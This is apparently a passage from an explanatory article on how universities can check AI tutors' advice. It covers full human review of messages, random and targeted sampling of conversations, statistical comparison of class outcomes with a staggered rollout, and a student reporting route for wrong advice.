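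Checking a sample of an AI tutor's messages costs much less than checking every one. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), expert tutors checked each message that an AI maths tutor drafted for 165 pupils in UK schools, and revised it where necessary. The tutors approved 76.4 per cent of messages with little or no editing, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. Pupils in these sessions then solved 66 per cent of problems on the next topic, compared with 61 per cent for those who had human tutors alone. Checking every message works well while a tutor is on duty, but few universities will staff it late at night.

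If 2 per cent of conversations contain harmful advice, a lecturer who reads 50 at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of it. Reading 150 cuts that chance to 5 per cent but takes seven and a half hours at three minutes each. The lecturer would do better to pick conversations in which a student went from a wrong answer to a right one after a single hint, because a misunderstanding like the one about the lift can go unnoticed there. The lecturer has to look for the question the tutor should have asked, as well as for false statements.

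**Outcome monitoring** needs many classes. Take two lecturers with 60 students each, whose marks have a standard deviation of 10. Chance differences between the students give the gap between the class averages a standard error of 10 × √(2/60) = 1.8 marks. If lecturers' averages also vary with a standard deviation of 4 for reasons unrelated to AI, the standard error rises to

√(1.8² + 2 × 4²) = 5.9 marks,

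and a loss of 3.7 is undetectable. With 15 such pairs it falls to 5.9 ÷ √15 = 1.5 marks, and the loss would probably show. A single department will rarely have 15 pairs, so the job falls to the university. It can create the comparison by releasing a tutor to half the classes, chosen by lot, a term before the rest.

Comparing students who use a tutor with those who don't is easier but can mislead. Barshay describes a maths tutor for Arizona schools whose regular users scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils, perhaps only because they were keener on maths.

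**A reporting route** lets students flag advice that looks wrong. It works only if they notice the error, so it would not have helped the physics student. It can help a student whose AI tutor has recommended a statistical test that the lecturer ruled out, or misdescribed the coursework rules. As with a disputed mark, the report has to reach someone who knows the subject, can change the tutor's set-up and has to reply, so a button that sends the conversation to the software vendor is not enough. The person who receives the report should also warn other students who were given the same advice.

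Even when an AI tutor has not given a mark, the university can correct some of its mistakes. If the tutor told students they could leave out references and they lost marks for doing so, the university should restore the marks, as it would if a lecturer had made the same mistake.
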